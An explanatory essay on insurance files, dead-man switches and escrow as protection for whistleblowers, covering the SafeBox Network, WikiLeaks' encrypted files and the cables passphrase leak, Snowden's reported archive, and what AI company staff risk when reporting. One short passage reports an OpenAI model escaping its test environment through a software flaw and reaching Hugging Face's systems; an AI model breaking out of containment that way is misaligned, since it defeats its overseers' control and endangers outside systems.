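# Insurance files, dead-man switches and escrow as protection for whistleblowers, and their use for AI safety reports

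## What is a conditional-release disclosure, and what is it meant to insure against?

A conditional-release disclosure is an arrangement in which a person stores information that others receive only if a stated event occurs, such as the person's arrest, death or dismissal, or the arrival of a second report about the same wrong. The arrangement centres on the reporter, someone who discloses, or is considering disclosing, wrongdoing or danger at an organisation where they work or worked. The best-known users are WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, but less famous people have used the method too.

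One was Rafael Moreno, who worked for the mayor of Puerto Libertador, in northern Colombia, until 2017 and from 2018 ran a Facebook news page that examined public contracts signed by that administration. In July 2022 he showed his viewers a bullet that someone had left on his motorcycle with a threatening note. Dupont de Dinechin (2023) recounts in *Assassination of Rafael Moreno* that on 7 October he began sending material from his latest investigation, into sand taken from a protected river, to Forbidden Stories. This non-profit journalism organisation runs the SafeBox Network, which stores the work of threatened journalists and continues it if they are killed, abducted or jailed. On 16 October a gunman shot Moreno dead in the bar and grill he owned. Six months later 30 journalists and 32 media partners published the results of his investigations, using the documents and instructions he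 had left, his email inbox and their own interviews. A France 24 report carried by Raw Story describes this as the first time that Forbidden Stories had followed instructions a journalist gave before their murder.

The rules of the SafeBox Network illustrate what such an arrangement has to settle. Members deposit drafts and evidence, a description of the threats they face, and instructions for continuing their work. According to Forbidden Stories' *What is the SafeBox Network?*, 258 journalists and newsrooms in 36 countries have made deposits. Nothing is released automatically. Under Forbidden Stories' *SafeBox Network Charter*, the organisation first checks whether a member's murder, abduction or imprisonment was connected with their journalism, and only then takes up the investigation. Only journalists can join, which rules out an engineer worried about an employer.

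### Keys, switches and agents

Most arrangements of this kind use encryption. A program scrambles a readable file with a key, which is a long number or passphrase, to produce ciphertext that is unreadable without the key. Anyone who has the key can recover the original. The file may run to gigabytes, but the key fits on a slip of paper, so a reporter can give copies of the ciphertext to dozens of people months ahead and hold the key back. An insurance file is an encrypted file handed out in this way, with the key to be released if someone harms or silences its owner. The owner cannot recall the copies and can control access to their contents only through the key.

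A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a document. Changing one comma in the document gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can work back from the string to the text. Suppose a reporter publishes the hash of a memo in March and the memo itself in September. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and a match shows that the memo existed in March in exactly that form. Publishing the hash first is called a hash commitment, and it reveals neither the memo nor its subject. A match does not show that the memo is true or that the company wrote it.

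The event that causes release is called the trigger. A dead-man switch detects it mechanically: its owner sends a regular signal, say by logging in once a week, and when the signals stop, the switch sends out the file or the key. An escrow agent is a third party, such as a lawyer or an organisation, that holds the information or the key and may release it only under agreed conditions. Unlike a timer, an agent can make inquiries. Silence causes a dead-man switch to release the material, but at the SafeBox Network, a member who fails to answer for more than four months becomes inactive and the staff stop following up.

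The arrangement can fail in two ways. In a premature release, the file is disclosed even though the trigger has not occurred, because a thief copies the agent's files, a holder leaks the key, or a software fault sends it early. In a failed release, the trigger occurs but nothing is disclosed, perhaps because the agent is too afraid to publish, the server has shut down, or the only person with the key has lost it. Simple precautions against one failure tend to make the other more likely. For example, extra copies of the key protect against loss but give a thief more places to look. How a reporter should balance the two risks depends on the file's contents and purpose.

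### Deterrence, survival and company

"Insurance" is a loose word here, because people make these deposits for purposes that pull in different directions.

One purpose is to deter retaliation. A sealed file can do this only if the people who might retaliate know it exists, believe it will open, and would rather leave the reporter alone than see the contents published. The reporter therefore has to publicize the deposit but keep its contents secret, since a threat to publish no longer works once the material is out. The SafeBox Network keeps a public directory so that anyone can check a journalist's claim to have deposited something. Forbidden Stories reports that some members, including Alfredo Guachiré in Paraguay and Paola Ugaz in Peru, have announced their membership for this reason. It concedes that deterrence is "by definition difficult to measure", and its evidence is that several members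 have said the pressure on them eased. Moreno's death is not much of a test either way, because the deposit was nine days old and the people it might have deterred had had little time to learn of it.

Another purpose is to make sure that the information survives. The copy can be kept secret, and secrecy may help because nobody will look for a copy they don't suspect exists. It must be out of reach of anyone who wants to destroy it, and the recipient must be able to understand it. The SafeBox charter warns members that Forbidden Stories cannot pursue an investigation if it has received only incomplete information. Moreno's deposit served this purpose by preserving his investigation, though it did not protect Moreno himself.

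Whistleblowers may also want to avoid being the first to speak. Someone who suspects that colleagues have seen the same thing may be willing to report it with them but not alone. An allegation escrow keeps a report sealed until enough matching reports about the same party arrive. It involves no threat, and when the report is released, the depositor gains corroboration. Publicly announcing the deposit would defeat its purpose, because the depositor would then have spoken first.

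A single file can serve more than one of these purposes, though rarely equally well. Keeping the file secret helps it survive and protects a reporter who is waiting for others to come forward, but it can't deter people who don't know it exists.

### How often retaliation happens

The case for conditional-release disclosure depends partly on how likely retaliation is. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. When the record was unclear on whether something had happened, Beri and Baker gave a range. The lower end counts only the cases where it clearly happened, and the upper end adds the unclear ones.

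By that count, 57–67% of the reporters suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people (13%), including three employees of private companies, received death threats, and further cases are unclear. Reporting damaged careers in 43–57% of cases and improved them in 17–30%. Only four people (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it.

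Thirty cases is a small sample. Even if it were perfectly representative, 17 known instances of retaliation would fit a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%. The lists also favour famous cases. Beri and Baker think this probably explains the low figure for anonymity, since a named person makes a better news story, and it may inflate the retaliation figure for the same reason. The sample also includes only people whose reports got through, so it leaves out the people a sealed file would help most, those who were silenced before their information got out.

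An older survey also found reprisals, but at a lower rate. According to *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, from the watchdog group the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), 44% of US employees who reported wrongdoing suffered reprisals, up from 22% in 2013. Of those, 72% said the reprisals came within three weeks of the disclosure. If that is typical, a whistleblower who wants material kept safe has to put it in safe keeping before speaking up.

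Fear of retaliation also does harm, even when no retaliation follows. Beri and Baker studied people who did report, and found that this fear had weighed against reporting in at least 43% of cases, expected social harm in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in at least 40%. A dead-man switch does little to ease the last two worries, but a second, matching report might ease both.

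### What staff at AI companies stand to lose

For employees of AI companies, the likely harms are financial and professional. These companies pay partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units that employees earn ("vest") over time and often cannot freely sell. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity in the company was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he worried about what would happen to it. He had left to start a business and was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

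Daniel Kokotajlo had more reason to worry. He joined OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. OpenAI's exit agreement for departing staff included a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Vox, quoted by Futurism, reported that the promise lasted for life, that acknowledging the agreement broke it, and that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo refused, with about $2 million at stake, according to TIME. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the company backed down after press coverage. Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*, reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never enforced the provision and that he had been unaware of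 it. That may well be true, but a person deciding whether to sign could not have known it, and the clause could keep people silent even if it was never enforced.

Equity can bind people more simply, because anyone who leaves before it vests never receives it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI developer Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. A sealed file can do little about this kind of loss, because it results from the vesting schedule and doesn't require anyone to retaliate.

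It is harder to tell whether a dismissal is retaliation. In early January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, had raised concerns about child safety in the weeks before. The company told her she was fired for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised". It is unclear from the public record why she was fired. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger legal protection, place the case in a pattern of silencing but grant that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

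In a similar dispute, OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an outside research firm that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He says the company told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's email, and that the company had given her this access for recruiting. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct in handling information, and did not link the firings to METR or the incident (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later said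 that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

These cases show a difficulty in applying the SafeBox model to a company. An outsider can usually confirm that someone has died or been imprisoned, but deciding whether a dismissal was retaliation requires judgment. An escrow agent holding a file for Beiermeister would have had to choose between her account and her employer's. If any dismissal triggers release, the agent does not have to make that choice, but the file is then released even when the dismissal was not retaliation.

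A dismissed employee can also still talk, unlike a murdered journalist, but loses access at once. Korbak says that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. After that, a person has only their memory and whatever they copied beforehand. Copying material in advance is risky, because OpenAI accused the three of mishandling information, and whistleblower statutes may not cover material given to a private third party.

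Lawsuits and exclusion from the field are less well documented. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Breaking such an agreement can give a company grounds to sue. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit and expect anyone who reports to face serious social consequences. Exclusion is a reasonable guess because the field is small and former colleagues do much of the hiring, but their cases stop in 2020, so they can't be used to test it.

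### What goes into the file

The consequences of releasing material too early, or of failing to release it, depend mainly on what the reporter deposits. This material falls into four classes, and a single incident can produce all four. During a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened to an employee who saw the danger beforehand and told a government body. That employee might have had any of the following to seal.

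| Class | What it is | What the employee might hold | What premature release would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statement | The reporter's own account of events | A dated note: whom they warned, and what answer came back | Expose the reporter and any colleagues named |
| Internal documents about conduct | Company records of what people knew and decided | The warning email, the reply, the approval of the test | Breach confidentiality, and perhaps reveal trade secrets |
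| Hazardous findings | Results that would themselves help someone cause serious harm | A working method for exploiting the flaw | Give attackers a tool until someone repairs the flaw |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model | The model that broke out | Let anyone who obtains them run and alter the model |

If the release fails and the statement and internal documents never surface, the public may never learn that anyone gave a warning. Much less is lost if only the exploit or the model weights stay sealed, because readers can judge whether managers ignored a warning without being able to repeat the attack.

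A real document can belong to more than one class. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information at issue in the October dismissals concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such a description might be evidence of how a company behaves, but it might also help an intruder. The same overlap appears in a US bill, discussed by the Institute for Law & AI, that would protect both reports about a company's failure to respond to serious dangers and reports about security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal model weights. A report that managers knew their company guarded its weights badly is about conduct. If it also includes the steps for getting in, it becomes a hazardous finding, whatever the reporter's reason for including them.

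## What did WikiLeaks and Snowden arrange, and what came of it?

At the end of July 2010, a few days after publishing some 76,000 US military records from the war in Afghanistan, WikiLeaks added a file called insurance.aes256 to the same page, without explanation. At 1.4 gigabytes, it was about 20 times the size of the war records. The file extension suggested that it was encrypted with AES-256, a standard the US government uses for its own secrets. An AES-256 key is a string of 256 ones and zeros, so there are about 10^77 possible keys, far too many for any computer to try. The cryptographer Paul Kocher told the Associated Press (2010) that outsiders could open the file only if WikiLeaks had used an obvious password or made a catastrophic error with the algorithm. He could not tell whether the file was "a bluff" or "something more substantial".

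WikiLeaks told the news agency, "We do not discuss security procedures." Its founder, Julian Assange, said only slightly more when the broadcaster Amy Goodman asked him about the file in an interview transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *Julian Assange Responds to Increasing US Government Attacks on WikiLeaks* (2010). He said it was better not to comment, then added that it might be worth "ensuring that important parts of history do not disappear", which describes a backup copy and contains no threat.

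WikiLeaks copied the file to dozens of USB sticks and mailed them to supporters around the world with a letter that gave a fuller explanation. In the letter, quoted in Australian Book Review's *A bomb in every download* (2011), WikiLeaks wrote that spreading the file would ensure that the information reached the media and the public "no matter what happens", and would "serve as insurance for the well being of our project and us". WikiLeaks said that if anything went wrong, "a second mechanism" would make the keys public. It did not describe the mechanism, and there is no public evidence that it existed.

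Assange became more explicit after WikiLeaks and its newspaper partners began publishing US diplomatic cables, the confidential messages between embassies and the State Department, in November 2010. In an online chat, a Guardian reader asked him what would happen if someone took him out. He replied that more than 100,000 people had the cables and other material in encrypted form, and that "if something happens to us, the key parts will be released automatically" (reproduced in Truthdig's *Julian Assange Has a Backup Plan*). His lawyer, Mark Stephens, called the encrypted material "a thermo-nuclear device in the information age".

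In the same answer, however, Assange pointed out that several news organisations also held the cables. This made the information more likely to survive but weakened the threat, since five newspapers were already printing the cables. The same problem arose in January 2011, when the Guardian reported Assange's claim to have "insurance files" on the media owner Rupert Murdoch. According to the report, quoted in emptywheel's *WikiLeaks media files are they definitely Fox* (2011), these included more than 500 cables about one broadcasting organisation. The Guardian had access to all the cables and could have published these whenever it liked.

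### The later files and their keys

WikiLeaks went on posting encrypted files for years. These are the best documented.

| Posted | Size | What WikiLeaks said about it | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 1.4 GB | In public, nothing; to supporters, "insurance" | Not public |
| August 2011 | 571 MB | Key to follow "at the appropriate moment" | Unclear |
| August 2013 | Three files, about 400 GB | A defence against "prior restraint" | Not public |
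| June 2016 | 88 GB | "Protect our coming publications" | Not public |
| March 2017 | 530 MB | Passphrase to follow on Tuesday morning | Released as announced |

The stated purpose shifted over these years from protecting people to protecting publications from prior restraint, a court order that forbids publication in advance. If thousands of people already hold the encrypted documents, a court can prevent publication only by stopping WikiLeaks from sending out the key, which is one line of text. This purpose doesn't require anyone to fear the contents, but observers still looked for a threat. The three files of 2013, described in International Business Times' *WikiLeaks Releases Massive 400 Gigabyte Encrypted 'Insurance' Files On Facebook*, appeared shortly before a military court sentenced Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who had given WikiLeaks the cables and war records. Common Dreams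 relayed speculation that "insurance" was code for "back off". Nobody outside WikiLeaks knew what was in the files, and their size is no guide, since video or padding could account for most of it.

The 2016 file had a fairly clear trigger. According to Heavy, WikiLeaks would have released the key if someone had stopped it from publishing material connected to that year's US election. It published the material, so it had no reason to release the key. Most of the other triggers are much vaguer. The 2010 letter refers to anything going wrong, and in the online chat Assange spoke of something happening "to us". Daniel Domscheit-Berg, WikiLeaks' former German spokesman, understood the 2010 plan to cover anything "grave" that happened to the staff. He thought this might include Assange losing a court case, but he did not know what the file contained.

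Assange himself had reason not to release the key. IBTimes UK's *WikiLeaks unleashes new 88GB 'insurance file' onto the web* recalls a 2011 interview in which he told Eric Schmidt of Google that WikiLeaks handed out encrypted backups of highly sensitive material it planned to publish in the coming year. "Ideally, we will never reveal the key," he said, because names and other details that could endanger people still had to be removed from some of the material. Opening such a file would expose informants as well as governments, so anyone who knew this had some reason to doubt that WikiLeaks would do it over anything less than a catastrophe.

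In October 2016 WikiLeaks tweeted several long strings of characters labelled "pre-commitment". These were hash commitments to the contents of coming releases, and a hash cannot decrypt anything. But rumours were circulating that Assange was dead. Many people thought that the keys had started to come out, and some took the strings for the output of a dead-man switch. A 256-bit hash is easily mistaken for a 256-bit key because both are written as 64 digits and letters.

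WikiLeaks has deliberately released at least one key. In March 2017 it distributed an encrypted archive of documents about the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7, and announced when the passphrase would follow. It also complained on Twitter of an attack on the video feeds for its press conference and said that it was "activating contingency" (Schenk 2017, *Live Video*). It released the passphrase at about 9 a.m. Eastern Time, according to Vice's *Wikileaks dumped a cache of information on alleged CIA hacking tools*. The release shows that the technique works as a way to publish, but not that anything would have happened if the staff had been unable to send out the passphrase.

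Assange's personal insurance was tested on 11 April 2019, when Ecuador withdrew his asylum in its London embassy and British police arrested him. He spent the next five years in a high-security prison fighting extradition to the United States. In June 2024 he pleaded guilty to one charge under the Espionage Act, and the judge sentenced him to time already served, which let him go home to Australia. There appears to be no report that WikiLeaks released a key to any insurance file at any point after the arrest.

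Outsiders cannot tell whether the arrangement failed, because the owner never stated the trigger in a form they could check. If the trigger was Assange's arrest, the arrangement failed, but if it was his death or the destruction of WikiLeaks, the condition was never met. His colleagues may also have decided that opening old, unredacted files would hurt his defence, or they may have lost the keys.

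### How the diplomatic cables came open

The only archive opened against WikiLeaks' wishes was a 1.73-gigabyte encrypted copy of the cables that Assange had made for one journalist, separate from the insurance files. Like theirs, its security depended on its passphrase. When German media reported a leak in August 2011, WikiLeaks insisted that its insurance files "have not been decrypted" and that there was "an issue, but not that issue", as quoted in The Register's *We didn't leak names of US agents, insists WikiLeaks* (2011).

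David Leigh, the Guardian's investigations editor, got the cables from Assange in the summer of 2010. Assange first offered him half. Leigh wanted everything, and asked what would happen if Assange was on his way to Guantánamo before he could release the files. Leigh was arguing for a deposit, in which a second person holds the material in case the first disappears. In return, he promised to keep the cables secure and not to publish them until the agreed time. Assange gave in after two hours of debate. He put the encrypted file on a server for Leigh to download and wrote the passphrase on a scrap of paper, leaving out one word that Leigh had to remember, so the paper alone would not have opened the file.

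This account of what happened next comes mainly from *Leak at WikiLeaks* (Stöcker, 2011), a reconstruction for the German magazine Der Spiegel. After Leigh had downloaded the file, Assange apparently left it on the server in a subfolder that was hard to find. When Domscheit-Berg fell out with Assange that autumn, he took a large set of data from the server, apparently without knowing that it included the cables. After the first cables appeared in November, attackers flooded WikiLeaks' site with traffic, and Amazon, PayPal and Mastercard stopped dealing with WikiLeaks. Supporters rushed to preserve the material by setting up copies of the site. They also used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to each other, to share a compressed archive of everything WikiLeaks had published so far. The archive included the hidden subfolder, so thousands of people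 unknowingly had the encrypted cables on their hard drives.

It is unclear how the folder got into that archive. Stöcker traces it to the data that Domscheit-Berg had removed. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* gives a simpler explanation, that WikiLeaks' own kit for building mirror sites included the folder and nobody had noticed it because no page linked to it. The comment is weak evidence, but if it is true, Domscheit-Berg bears less of the blame.

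In February 2011 the Guardian published *WikiLeaks: Inside Julian Assange's War on Secrecy*, by Leigh and his colleague Luke Harding. It recounts the scene with the scrap of paper and prints the passphrase in full, including the word that Leigh had to memorise. From then on, anyone who had the book and had downloaded the archive could read every cable, but hardly anyone realised this for about six months.

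Domscheit-Berg had founded a rival site, OpenLeaks, and accused Assange of failing to protect sources. To prove the point, people around OpenLeaks began talking about the hidden file, and someone told a journalist at the German weekly Der Freitag where to find the passphrase. In late August the paper reported, without naming the book, that the passphrase was public and that people who knew the material could identify it. Amateur investigators on Twitter followed the hint. By 31 August a full account had appeared on a site where programmers share code, and a Twitter user had posted a link to the whole database. According to the Guardian's report, excerpted in *WikiLeaks breach exposes unredacted US cables organization blames Guardian reporter* (2011), the published hints all cited an OpenLeaks member as the original source.

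WikiLeaks had meanwhile tried to limit the damage. By its own account, it asked Der Freitag's editor not to allude to the book, and on 25 August it contacted the US embassy in London to find out whether the State Department had finished warning its informants. Over the following days it sped up its publication schedule and released 133,887 cables. It described these as mostly unclassified, but the New York Times found the names of sensitive sources in many of them. WikiLeaks denied that it had exposed any source, calling the claim "totally false".

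On 31 August WikiLeaks also distributed the 571-megabyte encrypted file listed in the table above. AFP's *WikiLeaks releases mystery file* (2011) reported that WikiLeaks had promised a key, but Stöcker could not establish whether the file held the cables. WikiLeaks asked its Twitter followers to vote on full publication of the cables and reported a majority of more than 100 to 1 in favour. The Guardian called the plan "grossly irresponsible", according to *Guardian calls on WikiLeaks to scrap 'grossly irresponsible' release plans*. On 2 September WikiLeaks put all 251,287 cables on its website in searchable form, with names unredacted in many and perhaps all of them.

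If the 2010 insurance file contained the cables, as some people guessed at the time, it lost most of its value that day.

### Who was to blame

In an editorial that September, WikiLeaks blamed Leigh. It wrote that he had "recklessly, and without gaining our approval" disclosed the passphrase, breaching a confidentiality agreement that the Guardian's editor had signed on 30 July 2010. WikiLeaks said it had kept quiet for the past month because any complaint would have sent readers to the book. It also accused the Guardian of breaking their agreement by keeping the cables on internet-connected computers, and Leigh of secretly passing the archive to the New York Times.

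The Guardian replied that WikiLeaks had told it the password was temporary and would expire within hours. According to its statement, quoted in The Register's *All WikiLeaks' secret US cables are on BitTorrent in full* (2011), the two sides had agreed that the server would go offline and all files would be removed. The Guardian said nobody at the paper knew that the same file, with the same password, had later appeared on BitTorrent. It added that WikiLeaks had not objected when the book came out and had had seven months to remove the files. The Independent reported a further defence, that the version then on the web was not the one the Guardian had accessed. This seems to contradict the statement about "the same file", unless the Guardian meant a different copy.

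The word "temporary" seems to have caused much of the trouble. A website password can expire because the site checks it at every login and can start refusing it. But no outside party checks the passphrase to an encrypted file, so it will always open every copy of that file. Assange could have encrypted the cables again with a new passphrase, but the old one would still have opened the old copies. If he did call the password temporary, only the download could have been temporary. Leigh, who had needed to set up the encryption software on his laptop for the purpose, may well not have seen the difference.

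The Guardian's point about the seven months is weaker than it sounds because, as The Register noted, deleting or moving the file on WikiLeaks' own site would have achieved nothing once copies were on BitTorrent. Warning informants earlier might have helped, if WikiLeaks knew earlier that the passphrase was out. WikiLeaks' editorial says knowledge of the passphrase had "spread privately over several months" but does not say when Assange found out.

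Each side made a mistake that would have been harmless without the other's. Leigh could have changed a few letters of the passphrase in his book without harming the story. Assange could have deleted the file, or at least not left it on a server that other people copied. Leaving a word out of the written passphrase protected it from an enemy who found the paper, but Assange had no similar protection against a partner who thought the passphrase had expired.

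The cables had leaked before. According to The Register, someone inside WikiLeaks gave the database to a freelance journalist, Heather Brooke, in 2010 without Assange's permission. In that case too, a person released the material without anyone breaking the encryption.

Assange alone was responsible for the last step. In a joint statement, his former partners the Guardian, the New York Times, El País and Der Spiegel condemned the "needless publication of the complete data" and said the decision was "his, and his alone". Satter (2011), in *WikiLeaks reveals all, media groups criticize move*, reports that Le Monde planned to sign as well. WikiLeaks argued that the cables were already spreading to governments and intelligence contractors, so the public and the people at risk ought to have them too. This argument has some merit, since informants can't look for their own names in a file that only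 the secret police have found. But obtaining the leaked archive took some effort and skill, and WikiLeaks then let anyone search it. Analysts cited in The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks, already leaking, releases all its US cables unredacted* thought Assange had simply decided to take the lead in a leak he could no longer stop.

### What happened to the people named

The archive contained several thousand cables marked "strictly protect", a sign that US officials thought the source would be in danger if identified. It also named victims of sexual offences and people persecuted by their governments, according to a Guardian passage cited in the BBC's *Anger as Wikileaks releases all US cables unredacted*. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, suspended its copy of WikiLeaks' site that week. The group said nobody had yet shown that the disclosures had put lives in danger,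 but that they could lead to dismissals, physical attacks and other reprisals. It also said it lacked the staff to check each cable.

At least one reprisal soon followed. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported in September 2011 that Argaw Ashine, an Ethiopian reporter named in one of the cables, had fled his country after officials interrogated him about a government source mentioned there. Lawyers for the United States told a London court in 2020 that some sources named in WikiLeaks' publications had later disappeared, but that the government could not prove the publications were the reason. Neither Ashine nor these sources had agreed to be part of anyone's insurance. The known harm is smaller than officials and newspapers feared in 2011, but the actual harm may be greater than what is known, because a government that punishes an informant has little reason to announce how it found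 them.

### What Snowden arranged

Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, and identified himself as their source in June 2013 while in Hong Kong. His clearest public statement about insurance came in an online chat with Guardian readers on 17 June, when he said that the US government could not cover this up "by jailing or murdering me", and that the truth was coming. He mentioned no file, key or switch, and could equally have meant only that reporters already had the documents.

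Glenn Greenwald, the Guardian journalist who had received much of the material, described the sealed archive to Eli Lake of the Daily Beast on 25 June, when Snowden was stuck in the transit area of a Moscow airport. Gilmore (2013), in *Snowden "fabricated digital keys" to get access to*, forwarded Lake's article to a cryptography mailing list. Greenwald said that "many different people around the world" held encrypted archives but did not have the passwords. Snowden had told him that these people would get access to everything "if anything happens at all to Edward Snowden". Greenwald was relaying Snowden's account and did not claim to have seen the arrangement. Lake also quoted a less direct source, a former counterintelligence officer whose contacts believed that Snowden had "stashed files all over the Internet".

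In July Greenwald made the condition much narrower. He said the plan was "more nuanced" than releasing things if Snowden died, and was meant to guard against "extremely rogue behavior" by the United States, by which he meant violence designed to kill Snowden. An arrest would have released the archive under the June wording but not under the July wording. Greenwald may have been correcting a loose phrase, or Snowden may have changed his mind. Schneier (2013), in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, quotes Greenwald's July remark and objects that such a switch might tempt somebody else to kill Snowden. That month Greenwald also told the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* that the US government should be praying that nothing happened to Snowden. When news agencies reported this as a threat, he protested that he was only describing a precaution.

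In October 2013 Snowden told James Risen of the *New York Times* that he had given all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and had taken none to Russia. He said he had kept no copies because carrying another set onward would not have served the public interest. This also meant that Russian officials could not take the files from him.

A month later Mark Hosenball of Reuters reported that British and American intelligence officials were worried about a "doomsday" cache. His sources, current and former officials and others whom he did not name, said that Snowden had stored heavily encrypted material online, including the names of intelligence staff. One source called it an insurance policy against arrest or physical harm. Two said that at least three people held the passwords, which worked only during a short period each day.

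These statements are partly compatible. Someone who keeps no copy can still have left encrypted copies with others, as Greenwald described. But Snowden told Risen that he had given the documents to the journalists in Hong Kong, which makes it unlikely that "many different people around the world" held copies, unless the journalists passed the archives on or Snowden had sent them out earlier. The officials' account of a password that worked for only part of the day also has a technical problem. As the case of the cables showed, the passphrase to an encrypted file works at any hour on any copy. Only a server that controls access could impose a time limit, and people who already held the file would not need the server. Either the cache worked quite differently from the archives Greenwald described, or the detail was garbled before it reached Reuters.

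Snowden has not published a design for an insurance file. Quartz's *How Edward Snowden's encrypted insurance file might work* suggested that he might have used threshold sharing, with the key split among several people, and others have often repeated this guess as fact. No holder has come forward with a verified archive, and no trigger or release is known. The documented facts are that Greenwald said the arrangement existed and that some officials believed him or had their own reasons to think so.

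### What the files did for their owners

Assange's insurance file did not stop police from arresting him, prosecutors from charging him, or companies from cutting off WikiLeaks' payments and web hosting. British police first arrested him in December 2010, four months after the file appeared, in connection with a Swedish investigation of alleged sexual offences. At most, the file may have discouraged something worse, such as a kidnapping or killing. Neither happened, but there are other good explanations. He was in Britain, a close US ally where an American operation against him would have caused a diplomatic crisis, and later in the embassy of a state that had granted him asylum. He was also one of the most closely watched people in the world.

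It is unclear whether the insurance files worked as a backup. When Domscheit-Berg left WikiLeaks, he took unpublished submissions with him, and in August 2011 he said he had destroyed them to protect the sources. Assange said the lost material included video of a US airstrike in Afghanistan, and WikiLeaks said it included documents from Bank of America. Domscheit-Berg disputed the claim about the bank. Stephens had listed an Afghan airstrike video and Bank of America documents among the contents of the sealed files. If he was right and it was the same material, WikiLeaks could have restored it by opening its own insurance files. It did not, so perhaps Stephens was misinformed, or WikiLeaks no longer had a working key. The material WikiLeaks did publish survived anyway, with help from newspapers and supporters who held readable copies.

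Readable copies mattered even more in Snowden's case. Greenwald had thousands of unencrypted documents before he mentioned an archive, and other reporters had their own sets. The disclosures continued for years without anyone needing a key. The United States charged Snowden with espionage offences and cancelled his passport in June 2013, at about the time Greenwald described the insurance. Snowden has remained free because Russia let him stay, first with temporary asylum in August 2013 and then with citizenship in 2022. Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, and it had its own reasons to shelter someone who had embarrassed Washington. American agents could hardly have seized him in Moscow even if there had been no sealed archive. The officials who spoke to Reuters did take the cache seriously, which a deterrent requires, but none of them is on record as saying the government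 held back because of it.

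## Does the threat of release deter retaliation?

In July 2013 Glenn Greenwald told the Associated Press that Snowden's arrangement was meant "to ensure that nobody feels incentivized" to kill Snowden, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden revelations*. An official who wanted Snowden dead would presumably want to stop further disclosures, and killing him would defeat that purpose if his death opened the whole archive.

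The threat of release deters retaliation only if the people who might retaliate believe that the file is real and would hurt them, that it will come out if they retaliate, and that it will stay sealed if they don't. If a company expects its memos to be published whatever it does, the threat gives it little reason not to fire the person who copied them.

### A simple model

An invented example can illustrate how these beliefs combine. Suppose an employer would gain B from retaliating against a reporter and would lose H if the file came out. It thinks the file will come out with probability p if it retaliates and with probability q if it does not. Retaliating is then worth B − pH on average, and refraining is worth −qH. Refraining is the better choice only if

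(p − q) × H > B

Suppose release of the file would do the employer 100 units of harm (H), and retaliation would bring it 20 units of benefit (B). If the chance of release is 0.6 after retaliation (p) and 0.1 without it (q), retaliation adds 50 to the employer's expected loss. That is more than the benefit of 20, so the threat deters. Now suppose the employer learns that one of the people holding the key is careless, and raises its estimate of q to 0.45. Retaliation then adds only 15 to the expected loss, so the employer goes ahead. H and p are unchanged, but the threat no longer deters because the file is now more likely to come out even without retaliation.

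All four numbers are the employer's estimates, so even a perfect switch won't deter an employer who doesn't believe in it, while a file of random noise might work very well if the employer thinks it is real. *dead man switch* (StealthMonger, 2013), a pseudonymous post to a cryptography mailing list, argued that the NSA could not check whether some lawyer had instructions to release Snowden's key, but could not risk assuming that the claim was a bluff. This argument holds only if H is very large compared with B. With the numbers above and q at 0.1, the employer must put p above 0.3 before the threat works. If H were 1,000 instead of 100, any p above 0.12 would be enough. An intelligence agency may face losses on that scale, but a company deciding whether to keep a troublesome engineer often won't.

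It is hard to make the release of files after retaliation more likely without also raising the chance that they leak anyway. Snowden assured a former US senator, Gordon Humphrey, that nobody could get the secrets out of him, even by torture. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snowden says data can't leak if he doesn't want it to* asked who could then open the files. If nobody could, it was hard to believe that they would come out on his death, but anyone who could open them could also leak them.

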